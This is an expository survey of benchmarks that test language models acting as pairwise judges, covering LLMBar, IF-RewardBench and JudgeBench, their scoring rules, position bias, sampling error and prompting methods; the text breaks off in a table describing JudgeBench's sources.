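# Benchmarks for language models that judge which of two responses is better: design and coverage across modalities

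## What a judge benchmark contains and how it is scored

A judge benchmark is a test for language models that grade the work of other models. Each item has a prompt, two responses to it and a label that marks the better one. The judge, meaning a language model together with its grading instructions, reads the prompt and both responses without the label and picks the better response. Its score is roughly the share of items on which its pick matches the label, but the scoring rule varies between benchmarks, and the same judge can score 75% under one rule and 56% under another.

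Researchers turned to language models as judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on training from feedback, put the price of 1,000 comparisons at $300 for humans and $12 for prompted language models. To rank models, researchers have a judge compare each model's responses with those of a fixed reference model, and report how often the model wins. To train a model, they turn the judge's verdicts into a reward that trains it to produce the preferred kind of response. A judge can also select a model's answer through a procedure known as best-of-N, in which the model generates N responses and the judge keeps the best.

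The judge's mistakes affect all of these uses, but some more than others. A ranking averages over hundreds of verdicts, so individual mistakes matter less. The judges in AlpacaFarm matched the human majority on only 65% of individual comparisons, but ranked training methods in almost the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.98). Best-of-N uses each choice separately, so mistakes don't average out. In training, Dubois and colleagues saw models improve as they optimised harder against a learned reward and then get worse, because the reward only approximated what people wanted.

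Judges can also make basic mistakes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. At least one question was elementary, and GPT-4 could solve it when asked directly, but the answers it was shown misled it. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still misjudge answers to it, so judging ability needs to be tested separately.

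### Pairs and their labels

Formally, a pair is a tuple (*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂, *ℓ*), where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, and the label *ℓ* is 1 or 2 according to which response is better. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether judges notice when a response ignores its instructions. The response that the label marks as better is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. The pair does not specify the order in which the judge reads the responses, so the tester chooses the order and can reverse it.

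Labels come from people, answer keys, checking programs or other language models. Human preference is the most common source, and the labellers may be crowdworkers or people with more expertise. AlpacaFarm recruited 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers after a qualification test, while Zheng and colleagues used 58 labellers, mostly graduate students. For questions with a known answer, an answer key can identify the correct response, which is then labelled as the better one. A checking program does the same for code. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses keys and programs to pair a correct response with an incorrect one. Labels from a language model are cheap, but a benchmark that uses them measures agreement with that model, including its errors.

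In practice, benchmarks combine sources of labels. Automatic checks sometimes reject a correct answer because of its formatting, so Tan and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, reread the responses and dropped any on which the model and the automatic check disagreed.

Human labels have always had the weakness that people disagree about which response is better. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote. Both rates are only slightly above the random baseline of 50% that Zeng and colleagues give for comparison.

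The 63% agreement in MT-Bench is not directly comparable with AlpacaFarm's 66%, and it makes the MT-Bench labels look a good deal worse than they were. AlpacaFarm's figure is the rate at which one crowdworker matched the majority of three others, with no option to call a tie, so chance agreement is 50%. MT-Bench's figure is the rate at which two people gave the same verdict when they could also call a tie, and Zheng and colleagues put chance agreement in that setting at 33%. With ties left out, MT-Bench agreement rises to 81% against a chance level of 50%, though some of that rise comes from discarding close calls, which reduces the number of votes behind the figure from 721 to 479.

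Doubtful labels also make a judge's score harder to interpret. If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the labels, scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. When a judge agrees with the human majority 65% of the time and another human does so 66% of the time, as in AlpacaFarm, the benchmark can no longer show that one judge is better than another. LLMBar addressed this problem by including only pairs in which one response is objectively better; two experts who labelled a sample of 80 pairs agreed on 94% of them.

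### Judges, reward models and forms of judging

A reward model is similar to a judge, but it is usually a language model that developers have fine-tuned on preference data to output a number instead of text. According to Tan and colleagues, a reward model scores each response separately and the higher number wins, whereas a pairwise judge reads both responses together and writes a verdict, often with reasons. The categories overlap, since developers can use a judge as a reward model by training on its verdicts. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers generated and edited images among other things, uses the term "reward model" for both. The distinction still matters a great deal for scoring, because the order of the responses cannot affect a reward model that sees them one at a time.

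*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise judging, which scores each response separately, from pairwise judging, which selects the better of two, and listwise judging, which ranks several at once. Pairwise judging requires many more calls as the number of responses grows, because *k* responses make *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Pointwise judging needs only *k* calls, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may drift when the judge model changes.

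Zheng and colleagues measured how much the coarseness of single scores lowers a judge's agreement with people. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of comparisons when it compared pairs directly and on 60% when the comparisons were derived from its scores for single responses. With ties excluded, both figures were 85%, so the pointwise judge was as good at telling good responses from bad but gave equal scores more often.

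Listwise judging yields more pairwise verdicts per call, since a ranking of five responses implies ten of them. It need not be very sensitive to the order in which the responses are listed. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) collected 15,000 rankings of five responses, and the chance of a response being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position in the list. With no position effect, it would be 20%.

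### Position bias

Pairwise judges often show position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because it comes first or because it comes second. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues used the same model to generate two similar answers to each question, then showed them to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75%. This is a harsh test because nearly identical answers differ in little besides position.

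The bias persists in newer models and also appears with ordinary pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertising, eight judges failed to give the same verdict after the responses were swapped in 31.4% of cases on average, and the best of them failed in 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

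No single correction for position bias will always work, because even the direction of the bias varies. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini showed no clear preference. On SummEval, a collection of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the second position when order swayed its verdict. In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position and DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference.

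In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) found that these flips came from the order of the responses rather than from randomness. They ran four small judges on 534 JudgeBench pairs, with the models set to always give their most probable output. Swapping the responses changed between 31% and 50% of verdicts. When they repeated the original order on a subset of 100 pairs, no verdicts changed.

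### Three scoring rules

Benchmarks usually guard against position bias by showing the judge each pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. This produces two verdicts per pair, which the scoring rule must combine.

LLMBar scores a judge by its mean accuracy over all pairs, with each pair judged in both orders. Zeng and colleagues also report an agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders, whether or not that response is correct.

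JudgeBench first merges the two verdicts into one and gives credit only if the merged verdict is correct. Some judges may declare a tie, so Tan and colleagues need a rule for that:

- If both verdicts name the same response, that response is the merged verdict.
- If one verdict names a response and the other is a tie, the named response is the merged verdict.
- If the verdicts name different responses, or both are ties, the pair counts as wrong.

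To rank models, Zheng and colleagues had used a stricter version in which a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any other result is a tie.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 scores the judge's verdict for each response order separately, giving 1 if it matches the human label and 0 if it does not. Hu and colleagues keep both verdicts as "independent data points", so 1,000 pairs yield 2,000 results. The benchmark excludes pairs on which the annotators tied, so a judge gains nothing by declaring a tie.

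For a judge that never ties, LLMBar's mean accuracy and the Multimodal RewardBench 2 score are the same, because both count the two response orders separately. JudgeBench requires such a judge to be right in both orders. A judge that is right 75% of the time in each order, with the two verdicts independent, therefore scores 75% under the first two measures and 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, under JudgeBench's. The table compares this judge with three that have no information about which response is better.

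| Judge | Orders counted separately | Both orders must be right | Agreement between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time, independently in each order | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Flips a coin for every verdict | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks arbitrarily but sticks to its pick | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Tan and colleagues describe 50% as the score of random guessing on JudgeBench. Under their own scoring rule, that is true only of the judge in the last row. A judge that tosses a coin each time gets 25%, and one with total position bias gets 0%. Mistral-7B with a plain prompt came close to total bias, choosing the response in position A in 624 of 700 verdicts, and scored 7.43%. A judge that picks the same response in both orders chooses each position once per pair, so Mistral could have been consistent on at most 76 of the 350 pairs. Even if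 it had judged all of those correctly, it could not have scored above 22%.

The misplaced baseline affects how the results should be interpreted. GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 50.86%, which Tan and colleagues call no better than random guessing. The judge might be guessing but picking the same response in both orders, or it might be right 71.3% of the time in each order with independent errors, since 0.713 squared is about 0.508. The score alone cannot distinguish these two cases, but the rate at which the judge picks the same response in both orders would.

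One can use the agreement rate to convert scores between the rules. Ignoring ties, let *a* be the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders and *b* the share on which it flips. The JudgeBench score is *a*, and the mean accuracy is *a* + *b*/2. Skywork's 8B judge, which never tied, scored 53.43% on JudgeBench and flipped on 18.86% of pairs, so its mean accuracy was 62.9%. Skywork's reward model of the same size, built on the same family of Llama models, scored 62.29% on the same pairs. A reward model cannot flip, so its mean accuracy equals its JudgeBench score. The two models therefore have nearly the same mean accuracy, although their JudgeBench scores differ by nine points.

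The worked example assumed that a judge's two verdicts on a pair are independent, but in practice they may not be. Under JudgeBench's rule, a judge with a mean accuracy of 75% can score anywhere from 50% to 75%, depending on how often its two verdicts differ. Two independent verdicts of equal accuracy would agree at least half the time, but Zeng and colleagues found that one version of Falcon-180B gave the same verdict both times on only 12% of LLMBar pairs.

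Which rule is better depends on how the judge will be used. Mean accuracy estimates how often a single call is right when the order is random, which suits a user who makes only one call per pair. JudgeBench's rule estimates how often a user who makes two calls gets a correct and settled answer. One argument for this stricter rule comes from Shaik and colleagues, whose four judges were right in the original order on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict survived a swap and on 47–51% of those where it flipped. A verdict that depends on the order is about as reliable as a coin toss, yet mean accuracy gives it half credit. Both rules require a second call for every pair, which not every study makes. Zhou and colleagues swapped the order for their other judges but, for part of the study, ran GPT-5.1 in only one order because of the cost.

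### Sampling error

Whatever the rule, a score rests on a limited number of pairs, and a different set of equally suitable pairs would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool. If the judge is right on a share *p* of *n* independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

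and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side.

JudgeBench has 350 pairs, on which GPT-4o scored 56.57% with its better prompt. The standard error is 2.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 62%. Only 42 of the pairs concern coding. GPT-4o scored 59.52% on these, with an interval of about 45% to 74%, so a ten-point gap between two judges on the coding pairs may be due to chance.

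The formula fails when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right at its highest reasoning setting, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) zero and gives the interval zero width, even though 42 pairs are too few to establish that the judge is never wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula is overconfident on small benchmarks more generally. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works near 0% and 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores. The Wilson interval is 92% to 100% for o3-mini and 44% to 73% for GPT-4o's 59.52%, the latter close to what the simple formula gives.

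When a benchmark shows each pair twice, once in each order, the standard error should be computed from the average of the two verdicts on each pair, because the second showing does not double the evidence. Miller warns against treating several answers to one question as if they were answers to separate questions. Multimodal RewardBench 2 does this when it counts 2,000 "independent data points" from 1,000 pairs. For a judge with 75% accuracy, treating the 2,000 verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of 1.9 points. If the judge picks the same response in both orders every time, the second verdict adds no information and the true margin is 2.7 points. For a judge that always picks the response shown first, the calculated margin is too large. That judge is right exactly once on every pair, so it scores 50% on any sample and has no sampling error.

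When two judges are compared, they have usually judged the same pairs and tend to get the same ones wrong, so Miller advises taking the difference between their scores on each pair. If their results were uncorrelated, two judges near 57% on 350 pairs would have to differ by about 7 points to be distinguishable. With a correlation of 0.5, about 5 points is enough.

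## Instruction following: LLMBar and IF-RewardBench

Benchmarks for instruction following test whether a judge detects when a response reads well but does not do what the prompt asked. LLMBar (2023) uses short prompts, each with one pair of responses. Strong judges now get nearly nine in ten of its misleading pairs right. IF-RewardBench (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is harder because each prompt contains about five requirements and the judge has to rank roughly seven responses.

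LLMBar has 419 pairs. Zeng and colleagues took 100 of them, the "natural" pairs, from existing preference data in AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², and built the other 319 to mislead judges. The labels in the existing data often reflected little more than taste. For example, one prompt asked for any yes-or-no question, and the label favoured a question about lunch over one about a meeting. Zeng and colleagues discarded that pair but repaired others. A request to "invert" a sentence about snow-covered trees was ambiguous, so they changed it to ask for a syntactic inversion and rewrote one response as "Covered with snow were the trees", which made that response clearly the right one.

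### Pairs built to mislead

In a misleading pair, the chosen response follows the instruction, often plainly, while the rejected response does something else but tends to look better. Zeng and colleagues made these pairs in four ways.

The largest group, Neighbor (134 pairs), uses good answers to the wrong question. For a prompt *x* from a dataset *D*, Zeng and colleagues look for the most similar prompt whose similarity to *x* is still below a threshold ε:

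*x*′ = arg max sim(*x*, *z*), over all *z* in *D* with sim(*x*, *z*) < ε.

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the prompts' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. The threshold excludes near-duplicates, whose answers would also suit *x*. The chosen response is an answer to *x* from a weak model, a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. The rejected response is the dataset's own answer to *x*′, written by a person or a stronger model. In one pair, *x* asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4, and *x*′ asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The chosen response is just "96", while the rejected one explains the general formula and never gives the number.

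For GPTInst (92 pairs), GPT-4 writes the neighbouring prompt and ChatGPT answers it. In one pair, the prompt is about the meaning of "smaller fish to fry", but the rejected response explains "bigger fish to fry". These pairs vary less than the Neighbor pairs because GPT-4 often just swaps a phrase for a related one.

For GPTOut (47 pairs), GPT-4 wrote the rejected response directly, with instructions to make it unhelpful but not obviously so. Most of its attempts failed because they were either correct or plainly wrong. Zeng and colleagues wrote the remaining 46 pairs, called Manual, themselves. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The chosen response is a single sentence stating that there was an independence referendum. The rejected response is a long paragraph about Catalan culture and politics that never mentions the vote.

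Zeng and colleagues then had four judges based on ChatGPT compare the two responses in each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped any pair on which a majority of the eight verdicts were correct. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected or removed the faulty ones, so some pairs in the benchmark differ from the ones that the ChatGPT judges saw. In the cube example, the weak model had originally given the wrong answer, 144, and Zeng and colleagues changed it to 96 only after the pair had passed the filter. Any ChatGPT judge that preferred the formula was therefore comparing it with a wrong answer and had not necessarily been misled.

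The experts who labelled a sample of the benchmark agreed on the better response in 57 of 60 misleading pairs and 18 of 20 natural ones, so the misleading pairs are not ambiguous to a careful reader.

When asked only to pick the better response, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of natural pairs and 73.1% of misleading ones. The second figure gives the four groups of misleading pairs equal weight. GPT-4 did worst on Neighbor, the largest group, at 64.2%, so counting every pair equally lowers the result to about 71%. ChatGPT scored 32.0% on the misleading pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because of the filter. But LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which was not used in the filter, scored 32.6%, so the weakness was not unique to ChatGPT.

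### Prompting methods for judges

Zeng and colleagues also looked for prompts that would make the same models better judges. They tested four main additions to the plain prompt:

- **Rules** tells the judge to put precise execution of the instruction first, not to accept more or less than the instruction asks for, and to ignore the order of the responses.
- **Metrics** has the model write up to three questions about what a good response to this particular prompt needs, such as whether it gives exactly three tips. The judge then sees these questions when it compares the responses.
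- **Reference** has the model answer the prompt itself first, and gives the judge this answer to compare against.
- **Swap** has the judge explain its verdict in each order. If the verdicts conflict, the model reads both explanations and makes a final decision.

The table shows GPT-4's results. The last column gives the share of misleading pairs on which it picked the same response in both orders.

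| Prompt | Natural pairs | Misleading pairs | Same pick in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| Rules | 95.5% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Rules, with reasoning before the verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% | 87.6% |
| Rules and Swap | 94.5% | 80.1% | 96.0% |
| Rules and Metrics | 93.0% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| Rules and Reference | 95.5% | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| Rules, Metrics and Reference | 96.0% | 82.8% | 88.2% |

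Rules alone accounts for 7.7 of the 9.7 points that separate the plain prompt from the best combination. Some of this gain probably comes from telling the judge what counts as "better" rather than from improving its judging ability, because Rules describes the standard behind LLMBar's labels and the plain prompt does not define the word. Anyone who uses a judge can easily do the same.

Swap made GPT-4 more consistent but no more accurate. Mean accuracy already gives half credit for a verdict that flips when the order of the responses is reversed, so resolving these flips raises accuracy only if the final decisions are right more than half the time. Asking for reasoning before the verdict reduced accuracy by about four points. Zeng and colleagues observed that the judge often favoured the more polished response even more strongly when it wrote out its reasoning than when it gave only a verdict.

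Reference can help a great deal when the judge can solve the problem but does not do so before judging. In a side experiment by Zeng and colleagues with two-digit sums in base 9, GPT-4 with Rules chose the correct answer only 21.3% of the time. Adding Metrics and Reference raised this to 93.5%. The same additions helped weak judges much less on the main benchmark. ChatGPT's accuracy with Rules rose from 30.6% to 38.9% on the misleading pairs, which is still worse than guessing.

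These results come from five models and one benchmark, which is a narrow basis for advice about prompts. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 open models with 15 prompting methods each, using both parts of LLMBar, 200 pairs from MT-Bench and 411 pairs of summaries written to specific requests. The baseline prompt already included rules like those in LLMBar, so the experiment mostly shows how much other methods add, which is little. Averaged over all models and datasets, the baseline scored 66.2% and the best method 67.9%. That method, called prepair, has the judge analyse each response separately before comparing the two. Metrics with Reference gained 1.4 points and Swap 0.6. Some elaborate methods lowered the score, and having several copies of a model debate in different roles lowered it by almost four points.

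The choice of model mattered far more. Average accuracy across the 15 methods ranged from 50.3% for Gemma 2B to 84.2% for Llama 3.1 405B. The models ranked in nearly the same order with the baseline prompt as they did on average over all methods (rank correlation 0.983), so comparing judges with a single prompt in a benchmark is fairly safe.

Comparing prompts is harder, because the best one depends on the model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Prepair had the highest average but ranked only seventh by each method's best result with any model. Weaker models tended to gain more from a well-chosen method. Mistral 7B gained 9.4 points, while Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.9. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of 14 methods for each model and dataset using the same pairs they used to measure the gain.

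The best prompt also depends on what the labels measure. AlpacaEval is a widely used automatic ranking of chat models. With GPT-4o as the judge, its prompt for comparing responses scored 70.2% on LLMBar's misleading pairs, 14 points below the baseline, but 83.7% on the MT-Bench pairs, about four points above the baseline. The prompts from two similar rankings, ArenaHard and WildBench, showed the same pattern. This is probably because MT-Bench labels record which response people preferred overall, whereas LLMBar labels record only which one followed the instruction.

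Wen and colleagues have since run newer judges on LLMBar's misleading pairs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and a small reward model from Skywork both scored 88.1%. With 319 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about 3.6 points, so these differences mean little. Wen and colleagues consider LLMBar close to saturation, the point at which the best judges all score too high to be told apart.

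In a side experiment in the LLMBar paper, Zeng and colleagues tested a harder case by adding a strict wording constraint to each prompt and making it the first priority. With Rules, GPT-4 chose the response that met the constraint only 46.6% of the time, and adding Metrics and Reference raised this to 55.6%. Real prompts often combine several constraints, and IF-RewardBench focuses on such prompts.

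### Checklists and the dominance rule

IF-RewardBench contains 842 prompts and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Of the prompts, 393 are single requests and 202 are the latest turn of a conversation, where requirements from earlier turns may still apply. The other 247 include a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model and takes priority over the user's requests. The prompts set constraints on things such as length, format, content, tone and persona. Many of these constraints need a reader's judgement, whereas a program can check the ones in RewardBench 2's precise-instruction subset.

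Each prompt comes with a checklist of its constraints, 5.4 on average. A language model drafted most of the checklists and people corrected them. Wen and colleagues then labeled whether each response met each constraint, using a checking program where the source of the prompt supplied one. Otherwise, two annotators, mostly students, judged each response independently and resolved their disagreements with a third person's help. The two annotators initially agreed on 92% of the labels, but much of that agreement would happen by chance because responses satisfy about three-quarters of the constraints. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67 at this stage and 0.87 after a further round of checking.

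In LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, the response that follows the instruction comes from a weaker model than the one that does not, so a judge that favours good writing tends to choose the wrong response. IF-RewardBench instead tries to keep writing quality roughly constant by taking all the responses to a given prompt from the same model. Length is also of little help to a judge in IF-RewardBench, since the better response is the longer one in 49% of comparisons.

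The yes-or-no labels still have to be turned into preferences. One option is to score each response by the share of constraints it satisfies:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *j*ₖ,

where *n* is the number of constraints and *j*ₖ is 1 if the response satisfies constraint *k* and 0 if it does not. This treats all constraints as equally important. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list IF-RewardBench among the datasets without weighted scores, so it offers no way of saying that missing the topic is worse than missing a word limit.

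To avoid weighing one constraint against another, Wen and colleagues label response *v* as better than response *u* only if

*j*ᵥₖ ≥ *j*ᵤₖ for every constraint *k*, and *j*ᵥₖ > *j*ᵤₖ for at least one.

In other words, *v* does no worse on any constraint and better on at least one, a relation known as Pareto dominance. With three constraints, a response with the labels (1, 1, 0) beats one with (1, 0, 0). A response with (0, 0, 1) can't be ranked against either, because it satisfies the third constraint, which they both fail, and fails the first, which they both satisfy.

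One prompt in the benchmark asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters. "I see three green trees in the street", with its list, meets all four constraints. "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat" is long enough and has a list, but it uses 13 letters. "She sees bees at the tree" uses only seven, but it is too short and has no list. Scored by share of constraints satisfied, the cat sentence gets three-quarters and the bee sentence gets half, so the cat sentence is better. Under the dominance rule, neither of these two is better, because each meets a constraint that the other fails, but the green trees sentence is better than both.

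Two annotators then checked each preference, and Wen and colleagues kept the 71.2% that both accepted. This removed cases where, for example, both responses broke a constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less badly. It left 9,145 preferences, or about 11 per prompt out of the 21 pairs that seven responses can form. The filtering makes the labels cleaner, but the benchmark does not test how judges trade one constraint off against another, which they often have to do in practice.

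### Scoring a ranking with Kendall's tau-b

IF-RewardBench measures how well a judge's ranking fits the labelled preferences with Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties. Let *C* be the number of pairs that the judge and the labels order the same way, and *D* the number that they order in opposite ways. Let *T*₁ be the number of pairs that only the judge ties and *T*₂ the number that only the labels tie. Then

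τ_b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D* + *T*₁)(*C* + *D* + *T*₂)).

The score is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for a random ranking and −1 for a reversed one. The labelled preferences contain no ties, so *T*₂ is zero if only they count. Suppose a judge gets seven of a prompt's ten labelled preferences right, gets one wrong and ties two. It scores (7 − 1)/√(10 × 8), or 0.67. If it had guessed on the two ties and got one right, it would have scored 0.6. A judge that never ties and orders a share *p* of the preferences correctly scores 2*p* − 1.

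Wen and colleagues tested judges with and without the checklist. With it, the judge decides whether each response satisfies each constraint, and the share satisfied determines the ranking. Without it, general language models compare the responses in pairs, and Elo ratings, as used in chess, turn the results into a ranking. They also tested reward models the second way. The table compares scores from both tests with accuracy on LLMBar's misleading pairs, where Wen and colleagues reported it.

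| Judge | IF-RewardBench, with checklist | IF-RewardBench, without checklist | LLMBar, misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 85.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 | 83.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | – | 0.133 | 88.1% |

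The Skywork reward model and Gemini 3 Flash score almost the same on LLMBar but very differently on IF-RewardBench. A judge can be good at spotting a response that answers the wrong question and still be poor at telling which of two similar responses missed a requirement.

If ties are ignored, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.609 corresponds to ordering about 80% of the preferences correctly, and the human score of 0.755 to about 88%. The human score came from new annotators and inspectors who followed the original labelling procedure, so it reflects more checking than a single reader would do. When Wen and colleagues took a majority vote over five judgements from GLM-4.6, its score with the checklist rose from 0.422 to 0.484. Switching off its reasoning mode lowered the score to 0.284. GPT-4 had judged worse on LLMBar when it reasoned first, but GLM-4.6 is newer and has a dedicated reasoning mode.

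### Where judges go wrong

The judges' main weakness is detecting violations. Wen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the reported violations are real) with recall (how many of the real violations the judge reports). On violated constraints, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.496 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.335, compared with 0.744 for people. All three models scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on satisfied constraints, but those high figures mean little, because a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 if all the constraints were pooled. Missed violations also hurt the ranking, because if two responses differ in a single constraint and the judge overlooks the violation, it gives them the same score.

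Judges generally did better on constraints with explicit standards, such as word counts and formats. They did worst on style (such as writing magical realism) and situation (such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War). They also fell furthest behind people in these two categories. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no judgment may be too crude for such requirements. Judges also had more trouble when a prompt set several tasks in sequence or included conditional requirements, and when the responses came from stronger models.

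Without a checklist, most judges did worse on prompts with a system prompt than on single requests. Much of this gap comes from 50 prompts in which the system prompt and the user often give contradictory instructions. In one, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The system prompt should take priority, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 both chose the response that obeyed the user. On these 50 prompts, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474. Guessing would give a score near zero, so these judges consistently put the user's instructions ahead of the system prompt.

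A system prompt causes DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 little extra difficulty unless the user contradicts it. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.208 on all 247 system-prompt cases and 0.397 on single requests. If each prompt counts equally, removing the 50 cases with such a conflict raises the first score to about 0.38. The same calculation for GLM-4.6 also gives about 0.38, slightly above its 0.359 on single requests.

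Wen and colleagues also tested whether a judge's score on IF-RewardBench predicts how useful it is for best-of-N selection. They generated eight responses to each of 300 new prompts and had 15 judges choose the best one. Scores on IF-RewardBench tracked the quality of the chosen responses more closely than scores on LLMBar and the other benchmarks compared. This supports the benchmark, though they measured response quality with the same kind of checklist and annotation used to build it. The practical differences between judges were also fairly small. Without a checklist, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored zero on IF-RewardBench, chose responses that satisfied 79.6% of their constraints, compared with 85.7% for the best judge, GPT-5-mini.

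The models in the original tests date from 2025 or earlier, and later models have improved on some of the results. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports a score of 0.411 without a checklist for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The best open model that Wen and colleagues tested this way scored 0.288. *Skill-RM* also gave Qwen3.5-27B a written evaluation procedure, with reference material and checking tools to use as needed, which raised its score to 0.524, just above Gemini 3 Flash's 0.513. Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on single requests and conversations, but lower on system prompts (0.413 compared with 0.489).

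## Correct against incorrect answers: JudgeBench

JudgeBench (2024) tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer to a hard question from an incorrect one. Its 350 pairs cover exam knowledge, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming. GPT-4o scored 56.6% in 2024. The best models of 2026 get about 93% of the pairs right, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, though it still distinguishes between smaller and cheaper judges.

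### Three criteria in order

Tan and colleagues begin by proposing three ranked criteria for deciding which of two responses is better. A judge should first check whether each response follows the instruction. If both do, it should prefer the one that is factually and logically correct. It should consider style only if both are correct. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?". The response "1+1=2" is true but unrelated to the question, so the judge should prefer "Barcelona", which is wrong but does address the question.

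Tan and colleagues use this ordering to argue against human preference as a source of labels. Crowdworkers can easily see whether a response reads well, but checking a proof or a program takes expertise and time. On hard questions, Tan and colleagues argue, people tend to favour the longer or more plausible response and so put style ahead of correctness. They do not test this by measuring how often people get JudgeBench pairs wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, reviewed disputed labels by hand and usually upheld them, but they could consult reference works and run code, which crowdworkers in a hurry seldom do.

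A strict ordering gives the first criterion unlimited weight, which is hard to defend when the broken instruction is a minor one. In one example collected by Tan and colleagues, the question was which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right, and the prompt asked for the letter of the chosen option five times in a row. GPT-4o correctly chose option I, the left lateral pterygoid, but wrote "IIIIi". Suppose a second response picks the wrong muscle and writes "AAAAA". Under a strict reading of the ordering, the second response wins because only it follows the format, but a student would clearly prefer the first. The first is better even for a program that accepts only five matching capitals, because the program would reject "IIIIi" and could ask again, but would accept the wrong answer.

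Other cases are less clear. If a user asks for a Python function, a correct function in another language may be useless, while a Python function with a small bug may be easy to fix. Which response is better then depends on what the user can do with each, which a ranking of criteria leaves out. The ranking is most convincing when "follows the instruction" means "attempts the task", as in the Spain example, and when small breaches of format count for less than correctness.

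JudgeBench avoids this difficulty because Tan and colleagues dropped responses like "IIIIi". The correct response in each pair has therefore also passed the format check, so it wins whichever of the first two criteria comes first. As a result, a judge's score doesn't measure how the judge weighs correctness against the other two criteria.

### How the pairs are made

The method works with any set of questions that has an answer key or a checking program:

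1. GPT-4o answers each question several times.
2. The key or program marks each response right or wrong.
3. Questions with only right or only wrong responses drop out.
4. Each remaining question supplies a pair of one right and one wrong response.

| Category | Pairs | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options |
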